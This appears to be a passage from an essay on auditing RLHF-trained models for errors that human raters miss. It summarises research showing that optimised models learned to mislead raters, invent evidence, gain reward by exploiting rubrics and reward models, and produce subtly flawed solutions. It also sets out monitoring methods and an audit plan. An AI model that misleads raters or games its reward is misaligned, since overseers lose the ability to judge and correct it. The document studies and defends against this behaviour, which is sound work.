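The critique doesn't undermine the human measurements. Raters saw two arguments for the same wrong answer, didn't know which model had written them, and accepted the trained model's argument much more often. The cuts to the passage in training may explain why the model learned to write such arguments, but they don't explain why raters were misled, since raters had the full passage.

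The experiment shows that the miss rate can rise sharply during training, even among screened raters who earn more for correct judgments. An auditor who measured the miss rate before training and used it in the previous section's formula to correct the error count after training would have underestimated the number of errors.

The programming result is probably closer to the original claim, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the programs. But that reward was a rule based on two simple tests, chosen to resemble the raters' habits. The result shows what can happen when training rewards the same superficial checks that raters use, but it is little evidence about what happens when developers reward programs for passing a full set of tests. It also needs repeating more than the question-answering results do, because it came from only ten raters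 and had a p-value of 0.049.

The size of the effect under ordinary RLHF is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that products trained on users' feedback have done so. They doubt that the experiment shows much about how strong the incentive is in standard training on raters' judgments, and think its flaws probably inflated the reported effects considerably. This is reasonable for the answers, because with the full text a model can earn a higher score by being right, so it has less to gain from defending wrong answers well.

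Their corrected run still doesn't show that the miss rate would stay low. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in that run, while the miss rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment with the general reward model. Leaving out false alarms, the audit would find:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 51% | 28% |
| Wrong answers that raters reject | 27% | 8% |
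| Wrong answers that raters approve | 24% | 20% |

Users would be better off, because they would receive fewer wrong answers overall and slightly fewer wrong answers that look right. But the error count would fall by about 70%, while the true error rate would fall by 45%. The corrected run measured only accuracy, so it can't rule this out.

Related work suggests that the problem is not limited to these two tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the highest rating, which the study reports as a 48% increase. In its Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language also became much more common. This supports the idea that satisfaction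 and misleading language can rise together. But the study doesn't measure how often raters approve outputs known to be wrong, so it doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A direct test would have raters judge the corrected models' answers from before and after training. To match the original comparison, it would need about 100 questions that both models get wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 14% of questions would qualify, so the researchers would need to run the models on about 700. QuALITY supplies the correct answers, so finding these questions would take no rater time. Judging both models' answers to 100 of them would take about ten hours, at three minutes per answer.

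## Ways to catch errors that raters miss

Wen and colleagues could count the errors that raters missed because both their tasks had an answer key. Most products don't have one, so an auditor has to measure misses on similar tasks that do, create errors on purpose, or help the raters.

### Tasks with known answers

The most direct method is to run the optimized model on tasks with known answers, keep its wrong outputs, and count how many of them raters approve. The outputs must come from the optimized model because a miss rate measured before training can greatly understate the rate afterwards, as it did for Wen and colleagues. The auditor should also mix in correct outputs, to measure how often raters wrongly reject them and to keep raters from doing well by rejecting everything.

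In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Seventy-five contractors then made nearly 16,000 judgments of its solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The solutions included equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each stage of training.

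Contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model could not solve consistently. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

This is separate evidence that optimization can make outputs harder to judge, but the cause differs from the one Wen and colleagues proposed. Their rewards came from human judgments or imitations of them, so a model could score higher by exploiting raters' weaknesses. Here a program set the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, so clear solutions earned no more than unclear ones. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

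The result is weaker evidence about misses in particular, because it combines them with false alarms. Suppose the overall error rate doubled from 15% to 30%. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate would have risen from 30% to 60%. That increase could come entirely from either misses or contractors rejecting correct solutions they couldn't follow. The time limit probably also matters, since a long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds than in ten minutes. Unlike Wen and colleagues' raters, the contractors earned the same whether or not they were right.

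The main weakness of known-answer tasks is that they may not resemble the product's actual task. People who catch most arithmetic mistakes may still overlook an invented detail in a summary. For a summarizer, single-answer questions about Reddit posts would be a better test than mathematics.

### Planted errors

An auditor can also test raters by adding an error to an output. For example, the auditor could take an accurate summary of the beach post, change one sentence to say that the couple kissed at the festival, and put the summary in an ordinary batch. If raters approve it, they have missed the error.

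Planted errors can be hard to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and hide a flaw in each. Other people then listed every fault they could find, without a time limit, and found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. Someone who overlooked the planted flaw might still have rejected the summary for another reason, so the other 73% is not quite a miss rate.

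Software testers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose raters catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and also reject 15 summaries with real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are 15/0.75 = 20 such summaries in total. But if raters catch only 35% of the real errors, there are about 43.

There is good reason to expect such a difference after optimization. Suppose half of a model's false summaries contain an obvious error, which raters miss 20% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which they miss 80% of the time. The average miss rate is 50%. If we keep only the summaries that one rater has approved, 80% of the remaining false ones contain the subtle error, and a second rater would miss 68% of them. A reward model filters outputs in a similar way because it predicts raters' approval, whereas the errors that the auditor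 inserts have not been through any filter.

The bias can also go the other way. The writers in Saunders and colleagues' study were trying to deceive, so their flaws may have been harder to find than most mistakes that models make. Planted errors are therefore better for comparisons than for absolute estimates. If an auditor makes the same kinds of changes to summaries from before and after training, and raters miss more of them afterwards, the new style probably makes errors harder to find. The comparison doesn't measure any change in how subtle the model's own errors are.

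### References

References save raters from having to research an answer themselves. Nakano and colleagues' software let their web-browsing model save a quotation only if the exact text appeared on the page it was viewing, so the model could not invent evidence the way the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

The model still wrote the answer in its own words, and a paraphrase can go slightly beyond its source, which raters will notice only if they read the extract closely. They also see only the pages the model chose. One published answer, to a randomly selected question about why some words are considered bad, came with extracts from three websites, but all three citations in its text lead to the same public-radio page. A rater can confirm that the page supports the claims but not that other pages agree with it.

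Optimization could make this worse. If raters prefer answers that cite only the more convincing of two conflicting pages, the reward model will learn to favor one-sided evidence. To detect this, the auditor needs a few people to research some of the questions independently, even though references were supposed to make that research unnecessary.

It is also unclear how many more errors raters find with references, because neither of Nakano and colleagues' comparisons with human-written answers had raters judge the same answers with and without references.

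### Critiques written by AI

A language model can point out possible errors for raters to check. This should help most when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm. A rater may not notice the invented kiss, but after reading "the post says they did not kiss", they can check that against the post in seconds.

Saunders and colleagues tested this with the same hidden flaws. They showed some people eight critiques of each summary, written by a model trained to critique summaries. These people found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. This 18-point improvement is substantial, at about two and a half standard errors, but people with critiques still missed more than half of the flaws.

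Critiques also led people to judge ordinary model-written summaries more harshly. People found a fault in 54% of the summaries without critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor faults, but people also reported serious faults more often.

Some of the additional faults were not real. For the deliberately misleading summaries, the writer of each summary judged whether each criticism of it was valid. Without help, 73% of criticisms were valid, compared with 71% with help. But people made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. An auditor who adds critiques should therefore measure the false alarm rate again, because a higher error count may partly reflect objections to correct outputs.

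A model may also detect a flaw without mentioning it in its critique. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognized flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two was shrinking in larger models. An auditor can partly work around this by also asking the model how likely each answer is to be flawed, and sending the answers with the highest ratings to an expert even when the critique is unconvincing.

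Two years later, another OpenAI team used RLHF to train critic models to find mistakes in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time for code with naturally occurring errors. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

The most relevant result for auditors in "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" is that the critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of the tasks did not involve code. This is direct evidence that raters approve outputs with errors that a critic can find. The count alone doesn't show how often raters miss errors, because it depends on how many examples the critics examined and excludes errors that both people and critics overlooked.

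The critics sometimes described bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have been right. Teams of a critic and a contractor caught about as many bugs as critics alone and reported fewer false ones, so people are still useful for checking the critics.

A critic can also share errors with the reward model. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same pool of people it later assisted. If those people all believe a misconception, the critic may have learned not to flag it. A critic from a different model family, trained on different people's judgments, would be a better choice, though it could still have learned the misconception from the web.

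More recent models can screen far more outputs than people can read. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, asked six language models to find exploits in 5,021 already labelled tasks and responses. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962. But on two data sets in which a model had used tools over many steps, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and their miss rates were about 25 to 28 points higher. The data sets differ in many ways, so tool use may not be the reason.

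Even a good detector raises many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an exploit, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest. That 2.2% is the false alarm rate of one of the best models in that test. In 1,000 outputs, the detector would flag 9 with exploits and about 22 without, so only 29% of its flags would be correct. Raters would still find exploits much more often in the flagged outputs than in a random sample, where only 1% of outputs would contain one.

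### Training for solutions that people can check

These methods help people judge outputs after a model has written them. Kirchner and colleagues tried to make the outputs easier to judge by training two models in alternation.

In each round, a small model called the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then learns to write solutions. Its prompt asks for either a correct solution or one with a subtle flaw, and its reward is highest when the solution matches the prompt and the verifier scores it highly. The next round's verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds, so it is less likely to give high scores to flawed solutions like those the previous verifier accepted.

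After several rounds, contractors judged the prover's honest solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the original model did. It solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", but they suspect that their design exaggerates it because the prover had to solve and explain each problem in the same text. A model that first worked out the answer in its own way and then wrote a separate explanation might lose less.

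The deliberately flawed solutions also became more subtle. In one from a late round, two roommates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounds up to four gallons, for a final answer of $100 per person. The right answer is three gallons and $75 each. Every step except the division follows from the one before, so a hurried reader can easily miss the error.

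In a pilot study with only ten contractors, their accuracy on these flawed solutions fell from round to round. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend. If the trend is real, a prover like this could supply an auditor with better planted errors, because a checker has already missed each one. But the checker was a small model, and the errors it misses are not necessarily the ones that remain in the outputs a reward model scores highest.

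The method also needs known answers during training, and Kirchner and colleagues have so far tried it only on easy mathematics. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. With a much smaller verifier, or one as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped in those cases.

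### Comparing checkpoints and scores

Some problems, like stock openings, are visible only across many outputs. If 2% of summaries mentioned an unplanned romance before training and 40% do afterwards, something is wrong, even if raters approve each summary.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find such changes. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each output against a written list of criteria. To create a known bias, the researchers added 0.5 to the score whenever a second model found a certain feature in the output, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight such settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

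An AI agent then received the prompts, outputs, scores and criteria from different points in training, but no information about the bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what the model was exploiting, measured how common that feature was, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version of the agent noticed the exploit in all six runs. It dated the start to within 16 training steps in five runs and was off by 82 steps in the sixth. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs.

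The agents detected the exploits. The reference dates came from model-based scores, but five of the researchers also checked, without knowing the dates, whether the exploits were visible around then. The exploits were features of style or wording that spread through the outputs. A factual error that differs from one output to the next would be harder to recognize as a pattern, and an error that was common from the start would not show up as a change.

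Another method is to compare higher- and lower-scoring outputs for the same prompt. If best-of-64 sampling picks a summary that mentions a kiss and the other 63 don't, the kiss is worth checking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 outputs, two for each of 16 prompts, with labels showing whether each scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for undesirable behavior that the reward model seems to favor and writes a penalty for it. A second language model then checks every new output and subtracts 0.5 points for each penalty that applies.

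Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and in a separate creative-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, average benchmark scores near the end of training were higher (3.84 instead of 3.39 for counseling and 60.8 instead of 56.0 for creative writing), but reward scores were lower. Retraining the reward model on the behaviors this method had found did not prevent exploitation.

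These gains don't show how many errors human raters would have missed, because they are gains in benchmark scores and models wrote and applied all the penalties. The method also depends on a language model identifying undesirable behavior. It can easily detect that most replies start with the same word, but if it has learned the same misconception that the raters hold, it is unlikely to write a penalty for it.

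### Choosing which outputs people label

When human judgments are scarce, it matters which outputs people see. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study this for an AI judge that a developer corrects with a few reliable labels before the final training run. Labels on the original model's outputs are often wasted, because those outputs still rarely contain the errors that training will exploit. The researchers therefore collect labels on outputs from a model already optimized against the uncorrected judge.

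They don't simply take the most common of these outputs. If an output has probability p under the optimized model, its sampling weight is

$$\frac{p\,k}{p\,k + (1-p)}$$

where k is the factor by which its odds could grow if the judge had underrated it. Suppose k is 10 for two outputs with probabilities of 50% and 1%. Their weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, so the first is ten times as likely to reach a human reviewer as the second, instead of fifty times. This "envelope sampling" leaves more of the budget for less common outputs, which may contain different errors.

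In a test with known answers, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer at least once would take about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model.

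A second test used notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues labeled only eight notes for each method and had a language model revise the judge's criteria:

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Overall quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
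| After training, labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Better labels prevented the damage but barely improved the notes. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for physicians, so the test doesn't show that physicians would have caught the invented vital signs. Envelope sampling can bring a rare error to reviewers, but they still have to recognize it. Physicians could probably spot invented vital signs by checking the transcript. Without it, a blood pressure of 120 over 80 looks normal, and their approval would train the judge to keep rewarding such inventions.

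### A plan for 500 judgments

Suppose an auditor is checking a summarizer after RLHF and can pay for 500 human judgments. Before using any, the auditor should have language models compare outputs from early and late in training, contrast high- and low-scoring summaries of the same posts, and criticize a few thousand optimized summaries. This gives a list of suspicious features and outputs.

A sensible way to spend the judgments would be:

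| Judgments | Who judges | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Raters | Known to be wrong, from the original model |
| 100 | Raters | Known to be wrong, from the optimized model |
| 60 | Raters | Known to be correct, half from each model |
| 100 | Raters | Random summaries from the optimized model |
| 100 | Experts | The same 100 summaries |
| 40 | Experts | Other optimized summaries that the critic flagged |

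For the first 260 judgments, both models answer questions about Reddit posts and explain their answers. The auditor picks questions that both models get wrong in the same way, as Wen and colleagues did, and adds correct answers from each model. Different raters should judge the random summaries, because people who have just seen many wrong answers may become unusually suspicious.

The experts need the full post and as much time as they want, and they should not know what the raters decided. They should record a verdict before they see any AI critique and another afterwards. If the two verdicts often differ, either the experts are missing errors or the AI critique is misleading them, and the auditor has to read those cases.

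Suppose raters approve 40 of the original model's 100 wrong answers and 65 of the optimized model's. The miss rate has risen by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 38. Among the random summaries, raters reject 22, but the experts find that 50 are wrong, including 33 that the raters approved. The true error rate is therefore about 50%, give or take 10 points. If an ordinary audit had used raters for all 500 judgments, its estimate would have been about 22%, give or take 4 points, which is a smaller margin of error around a figure less than half the true rate.

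The 60 correct answers are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely. If raters reject 6 of them, the interval around that 10% rate extends about 8 percentage points in each direction. The correct answers mainly show whether raters are rejecting a large share of correct work.

The 40 flagged summaries are not a random sample, so they can't count towards the error rate. If 29% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example, the experts will confirm about 12 errors. These errors give the developer specific failures to fix and show whether a suspected exploit is real.

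If the auditor can't find suitable questions with known answers, they can use planted errors instead of the first two groups. The auditor changes one fact in each of 100 accurate summaries from each model, making the same kinds of changes for both models. This shows whether the optimized model's style makes errors harder to notice, but not whether the model's own errors have become more subtle.

The plan works less well when errors are rare. If the experts find nothing wrong in 100 random summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be too high for medical advice, in which case the auditor would need experts to check more outputs, some chosen at random and some flagged by the critic.

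At ten minutes each, the raters' 360 judgments take 60 hours. If an expert needs half an hour per summary, the 140 expert checks take another 70 hours. If the budget shrinks, the auditor should cut the other groups before the 100 random expert checks, because only the random checks measure the true error rate on the summaries users will receive.
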